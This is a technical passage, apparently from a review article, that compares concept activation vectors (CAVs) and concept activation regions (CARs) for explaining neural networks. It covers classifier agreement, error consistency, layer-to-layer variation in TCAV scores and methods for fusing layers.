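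Some of the differences in accuracy are noise, because the test sets were small. The percentages for "interstate" fit a test set of 41 or 82 pictures, so the gap between the methods is only three or six pictures. An accuracy of 90% measured on 80 pictures has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points. We therefore can't conclude that "interstate" needs a curved boundary or that "spatula and nuts" needs a flat one.

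CARs had only a small lead on the 31 combined concepts, averaging 89.4% against 88.9% for CAVs, although in theory combined concepts should favour CARs. If one flat boundary marks off spatulas and another marks off nuts, the pictures with both lie where the two sides overlap. That area has a corner, so a single flat boundary can't match it exactly.

This study has its own bias, which favors CAVs. Each concept began as a label for a single neuron, and a threshold on one neuron's activation is a flat boundary, the kind a CAV uses. The neuron labeled "crosswalk", for example, responded to 89% of new crosswalk pictures and only 29% of other pictures, so a CAV can easily separate that concept. The effect is limited, however, because many of the labels were poor. Only 20 neurons responded to at least 80% of the pictures that matched their Concept Induction label.

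Another bias may favour CARs. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) report the same average accuracies in the journal version of the study, *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, and add that they tuned the RBF kernel. They tried values of γ from 0.1 to 50 and chose 5.7, which did best in validation. They mention no tuning for the linear classifier, and describe only a training set and a test set. If they used the test pictures to choose γ, the accuracies of the CARs are somewhat too high. Bergamin, who reviewed the manuscript, had asked for the missing kernel settings. He also questioned the purpose of the long accuracy tables, since they showed only that each method sometimes did better than the other.

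### When the classifier changes the conclusion

Dalal and colleagues used these accuracies to decide which source supplies the concepts that the layer represents best. They compared the sources in pairs with the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another. The p-values depend on the classifier:

| Comparison | p-value with CAVs | p-value with CARs |
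|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction and GPT-4 | 0.031 | 0.075 |
| CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 | 0.080 | 0.049 |
| Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect | 0.90 | 0.38 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, Concept Induction significantly beats GPT-4 only with CAVs, and CLIP-Dissect does so only with CARs. Dalal and colleagues fitted both and report both significant results, but a researcher who had fitted only one would have reported only one of them. The p-values are the same in the journal version.

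The reversal is small, because it affects only which leads are statistically significant. Both Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect lead GPT-4 with either classifier, Concept Induction by 4.0 points with CAVs and 2.6 with CARs, and CLIP-Dissect by 4.0 and 3.7. A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons would lower the significance threshold to 0.017, and none of the results would then be significant with either classifier. Still, anyone who ranks sources of concepts by accuracy should check that the ranking doesn't depend on the classifier.

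### Equal accuracy and different labels

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so the averages for Concept Induction don't show that CAVs and CARs are interchangeable there. For "soap dish", both were right 85.9% of the time, which fits 11 errors in 78 pictures. They agree on every picture if they got the same 11 wrong, but disagree on 22 pictures, or 28%, if they had no errors in common.

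More generally, suppose the accuracies are a and b. When there are only two possible labels, the classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If they are right more than half the time, this gives

a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

The two classifiers agree least when they share no errors, and most when the less accurate one also makes all of the other's errors. Average agreement must be between 83% and about 98% for the 69 Concept Induction concepts, and between 76% and 98% for the birds in ResNet-50.

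The choice of classifier for labeling pictures would hardly matter at the top of these ranges, but at the bottom the two classifiers would disagree on about one picture in six for Concept Induction and one in four for the birds. Accuracy figures are consistent with either case, so one has to compare the labels picture by picture, as Tětková and colleagues did.

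## How often the two methods label the same example alike

Tětková and colleagues measured how often CAVs and CARs agreed at every layer of several networks. In later layers the labels matched for more than 80% of the examples, and they concluded that concept-based explanation is robust to the choice between the two methods. That level of agreement doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because two classifiers that each label 90% of the examples correctly must agree on at least 80% of them.

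According to Tětková's list of publications, the peer-reviewed version appeared at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in July 2024. None of the group's later papers on the list, which runs to July 2025, repeats the comparison.

### Concept sets from a knowledge graph

The study mainly aimed to make concept sets easier to collect. Its method starts from a knowledge graph, a database that links things by relations such as "is a kind of". The researchers took three broad concepts (sport, fruit and motor vehicle) from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and two levels of narrower concepts under each, such as "berry" under "fruit". They matched these to entries in Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia, to give each concept an unambiguous identifier.

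The pictures came from Wikimedia Commons, a library of over 100 million free media files. For each concept, the researchers randomly sampled pictures tagged with it or one of its subclasses. For text, they split the concept's Wikipedia article into sentences, and if that gave too few sentences, they added some from articles on narrower concepts. The negative examples were random pictures and sentences.

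Sets like these are very noisy. Every medium-length sentence in the article on fruit counts as a positive example of "fruit", even if it is about something else. The picture sets can also be lopsided. The researchers found 1,818 pictures for fruit and 1,431 for apple, so if the fruit set includes the apple pictures, as it should, most of its examples are apples.

They also collected pictures for bicycle, bottle, cat, potted plant and sheep. These five concepts are also classes in Pascal VOC 2012, an older collection of labeled photographs, so they could compare the two sources.

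All four networks are transformers, the design behind most current language models. Data2vec and ViT process images, while BERT and RoBERTa process text. The researchers used a pretrained version of each network and a fine-tuned version, which had extra training. The image networks were fine-tuned to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, and the text networks to recognise emotions.

At each layer they usually used 200 positive and 200 negative examples and measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation. This means dividing the examples into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They fitted both classifiers with code from Crabbé and van der Schaar, so the two methods again differ in their fitting procedure as well as in the shape of the boundary.

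A transformer layer produces a separate list of numbers for each word or image patch in the input, which for ViT makes 197 lists of 768 numbers. An analyst can average the lists, keep just one or join them all into a list of 151,296 numbers, and each choice gives a different activation space. The study's methods description omits this choice, so another team might get different agreement figures from the same networks and examples.

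### What 80% agreement means

The two methods gave the same label to more than 80% of examples for the Wikimedia concepts in the later layers of data2vec, where accuracy on the Wikimedia pictures was about 80–90%. Accuracy and agreement were both lower in the early layers of all the networks, and the researchers advise caution with explanations from those layers.

The paper doesn't specify whether agreement was measured on new examples, but it probably was. In 768 dimensions, both kinds of boundary can fit the 360 training examples perfectly, so agreement on those examples would probably be close to 100% at every layer. The lower agreement in the early layers would then be hard to explain.

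Whether 80% agreement is high depends on what the classifiers are for. If someone used them to sort pictures, switching methods would change up to one label in five, which is not very robust. But the researchers use the figure as evidence about explanations, so it matters why the labels match. Two classifiers can agree because they have picked up the same features of the activations, or just because both are usually right.

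If their errors are independent, two classifiers with accuracies a and b are both right on a share ab of the examples and both wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b). They agree in both cases, which gives

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate would be expected to agree on 68% of examples by chance, and two that are each 90% accurate would be expected to agree on 82%. An agreement of 80% is therefore well above chance if both classifiers are 80% accurate, but slightly below it if both are 90% accurate.

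### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that corrects for this. They wanted to know whether image networks and people find the same pictures difficult, and called the measure error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The score is 0 if the classifiers agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and 1 if they make exactly the same errors. A negative score means they share fewer errors than expected.

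Suppose a CAV and a CAR are each 90% accurate on 400 examples and agree on 82% of them. Each makes 40 errors, and they share 4 of these, the number expected by chance. Their error consistency is (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.

Now suppose that both classifiers are 85% accurate and agree on 88% of examples. Each makes 60 errors, and they share 36 of these, compared with the 9 expected by chance. Expected agreement is 74.5%, so error consistency is (0.88 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.53. Agreement is only 6 points higher than in the other case, but the classifiers now share most of their errors.

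*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two classifiers are equally accurate, and one copies a share of the other's answers and gives the rest independently, their error consistency equals that share. In the second example, the overlap is what we would see if the CAR copied 53% of the CAV's answers and gave the rest independently.

Geirhos and colleagues' results give a rough sense of scale for error consistency. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, people had an average error consistency of 0.33 with each other, but only 0.07 with ResNet-50. The highest value for any two networks was 0.79, on line drawings. Those two networks had different designs. A CAV and a CAR use the same activations and the same training examples, so one would expect them to share many errors, and a value near zero would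 be surprising.

The table shows how much the interpretation of an agreement figure depends on accuracy.

| Accuracy of each classifier | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement with independent errors | Share of errors in common at 80% agreement | Error consistency at 80% agreement | Error consistency at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 68% | half | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 85% | 70% | 74.5% | a third | 0.22 | 0.61 |
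| 90% | 80% | 82% | none | −0.11 | 0.44 |

Any row of this table is consistent with "more than 80%" agreement and "80–90%" accuracy, so the classifiers might share most of their errors or almost none.

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, would not help here. It has the same form as error consistency, but when applied to the labels, its expected agreement depends on how often each classifier uses each label. If half the examples are positive, two classifiers that are 90% accurate would typically use each label half the time, so the expected agreement is 50%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the examples, which gives a kappa of 0.64. That seems high, but it only shows that both classifiers can recognise the concept. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, make the same criticism of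 Cohen's kappa as a way to compare language models. Their alternative also compares labels but adjusts for accuracy, and with two classes and no probabilities it is the same as error consistency.

Wrong labels in the concept set can inflate error consistency. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and each classifier recognises what an example really shows 90% of the time, with independent errors. Measured against the recorded labels, each classifier is only 82% accurate. The two still agree on 82% of the examples, but the agreement expected by chance falls to 70.5%, so error consistency is 0.39 instead of 0. This could easily happen with the Wikipedia sentences, many of which may say nothing about the concept they are meant to illustrate.

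A difference in accuracy has the opposite effect, because it limits how high error consistency can go. If one classifier is 90% accurate and the other 80%, the maximum is about 0.62. If only one of them makes errors, error consistency is 0 no matter how many it makes, and if neither does, it is undefined. The undefined case matters little, because two perfect classifiers give every example the same label.

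The estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated a true value of 0.5 and found that with 400 examples, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. Tětková and colleagues' concept sets are usually this size. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 examples, and classifiers that are around 75% accurate and no more than 90%. A measured value of 0.53 for one concept at one layer might therefore reflect a true value of 0.45 or 0.6, although averages over many concepts would be more precise.

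Even perfect error consistency wouldn't prove that two classifiers work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms that produce the same list through different steps. Low error consistency is more informative, because it is evidence that the classifiers use different methods.

### Accuracy and agreement from layer to layer

In Tětková and colleagues' results, accuracy and agreement are both low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. The rise in agreement doesn't by itself show that CAVs and CARs become more alike, because agreement would rise with accuracy even if their errors were independent at every layer. If both classifiers improved from 65% to 85% accuracy with independent errors, for example, the expected agreement would rise from 54.5% to 74.5%.

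Calculating error consistency for each concept at each layer would show whether the two methods really become more alike. The researchers measured everything this requires, namely the two accuracies and the agreement. But their text gives a range of accuracies and a minimum agreement, which leave too many possible values for error consistency. Averages over concepts could also mislead. If both classifiers are 70% accurate on one concept and 90% on another, their expected agreement averages 70%, not the 68% implied by their mean accuracy of 80%.

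In these results, the choice of method changes more labels in early layers than in late ones, whatever the cause. An analyst who needs labels from an early layer should fit both classifiers and check the examples they label differently. In the later layers of data2vec, fewer than one label in five depends on the method, but it is unclear whether the CAV and the CAR mislabel the same examples.

The study also doesn't report how often two CAVs for the same concept give the same labels when their training sets differ. Such CAVs would disagree about some examples too. If they typically agreed on 82% of new examples, an agreement of 82% between a CAV and a CAR would be as good as anyone could expect, and the shape of the boundary would hardly matter. If they agreed on 95%, the same figure would point to a real difference between the methods. The study measured how much CAVs change when the negative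 examples do, but it compared only their directions.

### New negatives and new pictures

For this test, the researchers drew ten different sets of negative examples for each of the three broad concepts and fitted a CAV with each. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the CAVs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The averages over all layers of the pretrained networks were:

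| Network | Sport | Fruit | Motor vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (text) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| BERT (text) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| data2vec (images) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ViT (images) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Tětková and colleagues take these values as evidence of high robustness. The values are far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. But changing only the negative examples still left angles of 31° (a similarity of 0.86) and 54° (a similarity of 0.59) between the vectors.

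The angle between two CAVs can affect TCAV scores, which depend on the sign of each input's sensitivity to the concept. If gradients pointed in random directions, two CAVs 31° apart would give sensitivities of opposite sign for 17% of inputs (31/180), and two CAVs 54° apart would do so for 30%. Real gradients aren't random, so the actual figures could be higher or lower.

Changing the source of the pictures had a much larger effect. The researchers fitted one set of CAVs to pictures from Wikimedia and another to pictures from Pascal VOC, using the same five concepts. In data2vec, the cosine similarity between a concept's two CAVs was 0.15–0.35 for the pretrained network and 0.2–0.5 for the fine-tuned one. These values correspond to angles of 60–81°, so the two vectors were often closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

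For comparison, CAVs for different kinds of fruit, such as apples and oranges, had an average similarity of 0.39 in the pretrained data2vec, and CAVs for different motor vehicles had an average of 0.43. Two CAVs for "cat" from different collections can therefore be less alike than CAVs for two different fruits from the same collection. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the concepts differ and fruit pictures from one source may also share other features, such as style. Still, the source of the pictures seems to affect a CAV's direction about as much as a modest change of concept does.

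The classifiers transferred better than one might expect from these angles. CAVs and CARs trained on Wikimedia pictures were 65–85% accurate on Pascal VOC in the later layers of the pretrained data2vec, and 73–97% in the fine-tuned version. If a CAV and a CAR are each 97% accurate, they must agree on at least 94% of the new pictures, but if each is 65% accurate, that minimum falls to 30%.

A CAV fitted to another dataset can recognise cats in Pascal VOC quite well while pointing in a very different direction from a CAV fitted to Pascal VOC itself. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions separate cats from other things. These directions lead to similar labels but can give different TCAV scores, so high agreement between classifiers is weak evidence that their explanations agree.

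The size of the concept set affects both methods. With 30 or 50 positive examples, accuracy was fairly low and, for some concepts, fluctuated from layer to layer. It was steadier with more than 200 and highest with 1,000, the largest number tested. The curved boundaries of CARs also became more stable when Wenkmann and Garreau added random examples to the training sets. A CAV and a CAR might therefore agree more often with 1,000 examples than with the usual 200, simply because both would be less noisy.

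### Recognising apples as fruit

Another experiment in the study casts doubt on the claim that the choice of method doesn't matter. The researchers applied the CAV and the CAR for each broad concept to examples of its narrower concepts, up to 10,000 for each. A good classifier for "fruit" should label most pictures of apples and berries as fruit.

In later layers, the CARs often assigned the narrower concepts to the right broad one. The CAVs' results were very noisy and varied greatly from layer to layer. The researchers concluded that CARs are better at showing how meanings are organised in the network, and that CAVs are more stable as directions than as classifiers.

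All the examples in this test should count as positive, so the gap between the shares that the two methods label positive is the minimum share on which they disagree. For example, if the CAR labels 80% of the apples as fruit at some layer and the CAV labels only 30%, they disagree about at least half of the apples. The study's text doesn't include these figures for individual layers, but if the CARs change smoothly and the CAVs swing widely, the two must differ a lot at some layers.

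A shift in the linear classifier's offset b between layers could explain how this happens even though the classifiers agree on more than 80% of the examples in the main test. Suppose that the CAV correctly labels 98% of fruit pictures and 72% of other pictures at one layer, then 72% of fruit pictures and 98% of other pictures at the next. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is 85% at both layers, but its accuracy on a set that contains only fruit drops from 98% to 72%. Accuracy on balanced data can hide such large shifts, and averaging over ten rounds of cross-validation hides them further.

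The directions of the CAVs seem to carry meaning. In another test, the researchers picked three narrow concepts, two of which belonged to the same broad one, such as apple, orange and football, and checked which two CAVs were the most similar. It was the related pair around 90% of the time for fruit and motor vehicles and around 60% for sport, compared with a third by chance. Results were similar for all the networks. The figure may be lower for sport because it is a broader concept with more branches. These figures are averages over all layers, so the directions could still be erratic at some of them.

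The researchers link the CARs' success in later layers to their earlier finding that concepts form more convex regions there. *Peeking inside AI brains* (2025), a news article from the Technical University of Denmark, explains that in a convex region, the straight line between any two points of the concept stays inside the concept. Convexity would make it easier for a CAR to cover apples and oranges with one connected region. It doesn't explain why the CAVs had trouble, because the positive side of a flat boundary is always convex, and a more convex concept should if anything be easier for a CAV to capture.

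The fitting procedure is a more likely cause, since stochastic gradient descent can stop at a different offset each time. One could check this by refitting the CAVs with the solver used for the CARs, or by keeping their directions and choosing new offsets. If the CAVs then behaved as regularly as the CARs, the noise would not have affected their TCAV scores, which don't depend on the offset b. If the noise remained, the directions would be unstable from layer to layer, and the TCAV scores could be too.

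## Why the layer matters

Two of the main findings seem to conflict about whether CARs and CAVs agree more or less in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the gap in accuracy between the two methods widens towards a network's output, which suggests that they agree less. Tětková and colleagues found that the methods label more examples alike in the later layers of transformers.

Both can be true of the same network, because agreement tends to rise with accuracy even while the accuracy gap widens. Suppose the two classifiers make independent errors at both an early and a late layer. If both are 65% accurate at the early layer, and the CAV is 85% and the CAR 95% accurate at the late one, the gap grows from zero to 10 percentage points, but agreement rises from 54.5% to 81.5%.

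Still, the accuracy gap seems to have been small at every depth in the transformers. Tětková and colleagues describe the accuracy results for CAVs and CARs as very similar, even though they fitted both with Crabbé and van der Schaar's code. Something about the networks or the concepts must differ, but we can only infer what it is from the published set-ups.

### Room for a flat boundary

Crabbé and van der Schaar's own explanation is that later layers are smaller. By Cover's theorem, a flat boundary can separate fewer labelings in fewer dimensions, and they note that linear classifiers often lose accuracy once a layer has about as many dimensions as the concept set has examples. The designs of the networks differ a lot in this respect:

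| Network | Numbers in one activation, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 2,304, then 512, 10 and 5 |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 1,488, then 2,944, 2,944 and 32 |
| Birds (Inception-V3, three of its layers) | about 350,000, then 220,000 and 2,048 |
| data2vec, ViT, BERT and RoBERTa | 768 per word or image patch at every layer |

The early layers of the two small networks have far more dimensions than the usual 400 concept examples, and the late layers have far fewer, while the transformers have 768 dimensions in every layer. So a flat boundary ends up with too few dimensions to separate the examples in the small networks but not in the transformers, which fits both findings.

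The digits are the clearest case. Suppose training gathers each class into a tight cluster and places every pair of clusters the same distance apart, an extreme arrangement called neural collapse. Ten such clusters need nine dimensions, and a flat boundary can then separate any group of them from the rest, so a CAV for "loop" could be perfect. Five dimensions are too few for this arrangement, and for some groups of digits no flat boundary will separate them from the rest.

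The argument is weaker for the heartbeats. Normal beats and the four abnormal types make five groups, which need only four dimensions, and the last hidden layer has 32. If flat boundaries do badly in that layer, a shortage of dimensions can't be the only reason. The network is trained to tell only two classes apart, so training doesn't reward it for separating the abnormal types, and they may overlap or lie in a row.

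Width doesn't explain the gap in the bird network. The gap also appeared in that network's last hidden layer, which has 2,048 dimensions. That is far more than the 199 needed for 200 species, and five times the number of concept examples.

One possible cause is the stochastic gradient descent used to train the CAVs. The transformer study used the same procedure, so it could be the cause only if it works worse on Inception's activations than on a transformer's. That is possible, because stochastic gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of the activations.

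The choice of concepts seems a more likely explanation. With 400 examples and 200 species, a bird concept set has about two pictures per species. An RBF classifier can label a new picture by the training pictures nearest to it, which will often show the same species and so have the right label. A linear classifier has to find one direction that works for every species with a trait such as a white breast. The transformer study mostly contrasted broad concepts such as "fruit" with random pictures, and one direction may be enough to separate those.

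Neither of these possible causes explains why the gap was smaller in ResNet-50, however. Its last hidden layer also has 2,048 neurons, and Crabbé and van der Schaar tested it with the same bird concepts, in an experiment they describe as a repeat of the first. The remaining possible explanation is how each network arranges and scales its activations.

To tell these explanations apart, one could train the digit network several times with 5, 50 or 500 neurons in its last hidden layer, and fit the flat and curved boundaries with the same solver each time. If the gap closed as the layer widened, the cause would be too few neurons in the layer.

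### Why concepts become easier to separate

In both studies, concept classifiers become more accurate with depth. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that one can't reliably describe the early layers in terms of the concepts they used. Accuracy probably rises because each layer separates the classes a little further. The review *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* describes experiments in which Naitzat and colleagues counted features such as separate pieces and holes in the shape that a dataset forms at each layer. The shape became simpler from layer to layer, and deeper networks tended to simplify it more gradually.

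In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured a related property, the convexity of class regions, in five networks, which processed photographs, spoken digits, text, movement data and pictures of blood cells. They took two activations that a network assigns to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them and ran each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the network still assigns to that class.

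They also used a measure that follows the data instead of a straight line. It links each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path between two members of a class and calculates the share of the path that stays in the class. With random labels, this score would be about 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of photographs and 25% for the four kinds of movement. The real scores were well above these levels at every layer, and fine-tuning generally raised them.

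At the last layer, each class region is always convex in the straight-line sense. Each class score is a linear function of the activation, so the points where "zebra" scores higher than "lion" lie on one side of a flat boundary. The zebra region is the overlap of such half-spaces, one for each other class, and an overlap of half-spaces is always convex.

But the result is about classes, and a concept often covers several. The union of two convex regions may not be convex. For example, if tigers and zebras occupy opposite corners of a square, the region made up of those two corners isn't convex. Even a single convex class can lie between two others, so that no flat boundary separates it from both. Convexity therefore helps to explain why both methods improve with depth on concepts that resemble a class, but it doesn't imply that a flat boundary will do as well as a curved one.

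In a short 2025 pilot study, *In Search of Meaning*, Bíla and Farkaš tested how compact concepts are. They fitted a CAR for each of the four concepts that Crabbé and van der Schaar had used, at each layer of a three-layer image network for the MNIST digits. They also clustered the activations at each layer without labels and fitted a CAR for each cluster.

Accuracy rose with depth for both concepts and clusters, and was higher for clusters. That difference is almost guaranteed, because a cluster consists of points that lie close together, which is what an RBF classifier detects. The clusters are still a useful benchmark, since the gap indicates how far the concepts are from being compact groups. The study included no CAVs. Fitting linear classifiers to the same concepts and clusters would show whether they are less accurate than RBF classifiers mainly where a concept is scattered.

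### One concept at two layers

An analyst who chooses CAVs still has to choose a layer, and the scores can depend on it. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs for the same concept at two layers can mean the same thing to the network. Let f be the part of the network that turns an activation a₁ at the earlier layer into the activation a₂ at the later one. They call the vectors v₁ and v₂ consistent if, for every input,

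f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Adding the earlier vector and then running the network has the same effect as running the network and then adding the later vector. If f is linear, some v₂ always satisfies this. But networks aren't linear. For example, a common step in image networks replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single later vector matches the earlier one for all inputs.

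Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f, consistent vectors exist only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly after each step of v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form when v₁ points in the direction of a CAV.

They then measured the inconsistency as the distance between the two sides of the equation, using small steps so that the activations stayed realistic. For "striped" in a late part of ResNet-50, the ordinary CAVs were less inconsistent than random vectors, so the two layers' CAVs have something in common. Adjusting v₂ to minimize the inconsistency reduced it further, but not to zero.

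Exact consistency is a very strict standard, and TCAV scores can match without it. The score uses tiny steps, for which the chain rule gives

sensitivity at the earlier layer = (J v₁) · ∇l(a₂)

Here J contains the rate at which each number at the later layer changes with each number at the earlier one, and ∇l(a₂) is the gradient of the class output at the later layer. J v₁ is the direction in which the later activation moves when the earlier activation is shifted along its CAV, v₁. This direction varies with the input, but v₂ is fixed. The two layers' scores will still match if their sensitivities usually have the same sign.

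Explanations from different layers often agree, but there are clear exceptions. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements, with pictures of simple shapes in various colours and textures, and trained a network on it. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but not at earlier layers. The concept classifiers were accurate at every layer tested, with more than 93% for the shapes and 96% for stripes, so poor classifiers don't explain the contradictions.

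To see how common this is, the researchers used a score based on the layers' statistically significant results:

layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers whose TCAV score is above the random baseline) − 1|

The score is 1 if all layers are on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50 (16 concepts and 6 classes). An average of 0.87 means that about 93% of layers are on the majority side. That is good on the whole, though coin flips would average 0.375 with four layers. Scores of 0.5 or less, which mean that at least a quarter of the layers are on the opposite side from the rest, made up 23% of the total for Elements and 14% for ResNet-50.

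Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the CAVs capture different components of a concept at different layers. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers instead of one.

### Fusing the layers

Others have tried to remove the differences. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, combine a concept's CAVs from all layers into one global vector, in three stages:

1. A small network for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs to a common length, and a matching decoder learns to restore them.
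2. A second network learns to place CAVs for the same concept from different layers close together, and to keep them away from CAVs fitted to random pictures.
3. A third network weighs the layers against one another and merges their vectors into one.

To get a score at a particular layer, the decoder turns the global vector back into a direction in that layer's activation space, and the usual TCAV calculation follows. He and colleagues tested nine pairs of a concept and a class, such as stripes and zebras, in three image networks. The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell for every pair in every network. Averaged over the nine pairs, the results were:

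| Network | Ordinary CAVs | Global CAVs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.168 | 0.053 | 68% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.096 | 0.045 | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.108 | 0.034 | 69% |

(The paper also reports a range ratio, but its values go up to 1.576, and by the stated formula it can't exceed 1.)

These reductions are large but not surprising, because the third stage penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, and gives that penalty three times the weight of the one that keeps the new vectors close to the originals. The reductions show that the training worked, but they are little evidence of whether the layers really agreed.

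Smoothing across layers can also shrink the differences between concepts' scores. In MobileNetV2, the average score for the class "honeycomb" was originally 0.572 for the concept "honeycombed" and 0.474 for "stratified", a pattern of layers. With global CAVs, the scores were 0.511 and 0.508, so "honeycombed" was still ahead, but only barely. In ResNet50V2, it still scored 0.12 higher than "stratified".

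A test with manipulated concept pictures gives better evidence for the method. The manipulation made "dotted" look important for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, raising its ordinary TCAV score there from 0.52 to 0.96. The score from the global CAV rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Fusion thus gave some protection against a fault at a single layer, although the average over all layers still rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

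### The penultimate layer as a substitute

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler shortcut. To analyse the last few layers, it computes the scores only at the penultimate layer, after which the network is linear. Every example then has the same sensitivity, so the TCAV score of a single CAV is either 0 or 1, and one multiplication of two vectors gives it.

The shortcut is useful only if nearby layers give similar scores. Aslam and colleagues measure this by averaging over the concepts:

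layer agreement = average of (1 − |TCAV score at a layer − TCAV score at the penultimate layer|)

A value of 0.75 means the scores differ by 0.25 on average. Every score could be off by 0.25, or three out of four concepts could match exactly while the fourth is completely reversed.

They tested 28 concepts in three image networks and a language model. Their preferred CAV, which they call SignalCAV, points from the average negative activation to the average positive one. The results for ResNet-50, starting with the layer closest to the output, show both how well the shortcut can work and how badly it can fail:

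| Layer | Faces | Skin lesions | Synthetic shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 3.4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Across three image networks and four picture datasets, agreement was above 0.75 in 45 of 60 cases with SignalCAV and in 35 of 60 with a support vector machine. Aslam and colleagues conclude that the final block of a network agrees strongly with the penultimate layer. This is a general tendency, but individual networks can be exceptions. In DenseNet-121, agreement on faces was only 0.20 at the layer closest to the output and 0.999 one layer earlier. Each layer in this design adds a few new numbers to those from earlier layers, so its own output may be unrepresentative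 of what the network passes on.

The ImageNet columns cover only one concept, stripes, and the classes zebra, lion, leopard and tiger. An agreement of 0.24 means that the layer's scores are mostly the opposite of those at the penultimate layer. Nicolson and colleagues also found that the scores for stripes changed late in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so the difference between layers is unlikely to be specific to one experiment.

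### Noise or real differences

Some of the variation between layers is noise. In DenseNet-121, Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" for people without blond hair. At one layer, the support vector machine gave an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.40 over repeated fits, while SignalCAV gave 1.00 every time. Both methods were applied to the same network, so the wide scatter came from the fitting. In GoogLeNet, He and colleagues found a layer at which every concept they tried scored high for zebras, which also looks like an artefact.

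A simple check is to compare the difference in scores between layers with the spread from refitting at one layer. For the skin lesions in ResNet-50, support vector machine scores had an average standard deviation of 0.27 over repeated fits, and scores at other layers differed from those at the penultimate layer by 0.24 to 0.32. Someone who fits one CAV per layer couldn't tell whether such a difference came from the layer or the fit. For stripes in ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.13, but scores at layer 3.4 differed from those at the penultimate layer by 0.56 on average, which is too much for refitting to explain.

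Fusion treats noise and real differences between layers alike. If a concept scores 1 at one layer and 0 at another, a global score near 0.5 would wrongly suggest that it has no consistent influence at either layer. It seems better to first reduce the noise at each layer, by using more examples or averaging over repeated fits, and then report any remaining differences.

TCAR scores should vary less from layer to layer than TCAV scores, at least where the concept classifiers are accurate. If the classifiers at two layers are each wrong about 4% of tigers, their labels can differ for at most 8% of tigers, so the TCAR scores differ by at most 0.08. TCAV scores have no such limit, because the sensitivity can change sign between layers even when the classifiers are equally accurate. The two scores can therefore match at one layer and be far apart at the next, even if both methods recognise stripes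 equally well at both layers.

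## Whether class-level explanations match

People who use these methods usually want a statement about a class, such as "stripes matter for zebras", rather than a label for each photograph. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared class-level TCAV and TCAR scores and found that they often disagreed, with TCAR much closer to the human annotations. But this is weaker evidence against TCAV than it seems, because the annotations record whether a concept is present, which is what TCAR estimates, whereas TCAV measures whether the network's output responds to the concept.

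### Scores for digits, heartbeats and birds

The researchers compared the two scores using the last hidden layer of the digit, heartbeat and bird networks. They calculated both scores for each class and concept pair over the whole test set. They then correlated each score with the true share of the class's examples that show the concept.

| Network | Pairs | TCAR and true share | TCAV and true share | TCAR and TCAV (possible range) |
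|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Heartbeats | 8 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.6 to 0.85 |
| Birds | 22,400 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0 to 0.9 |

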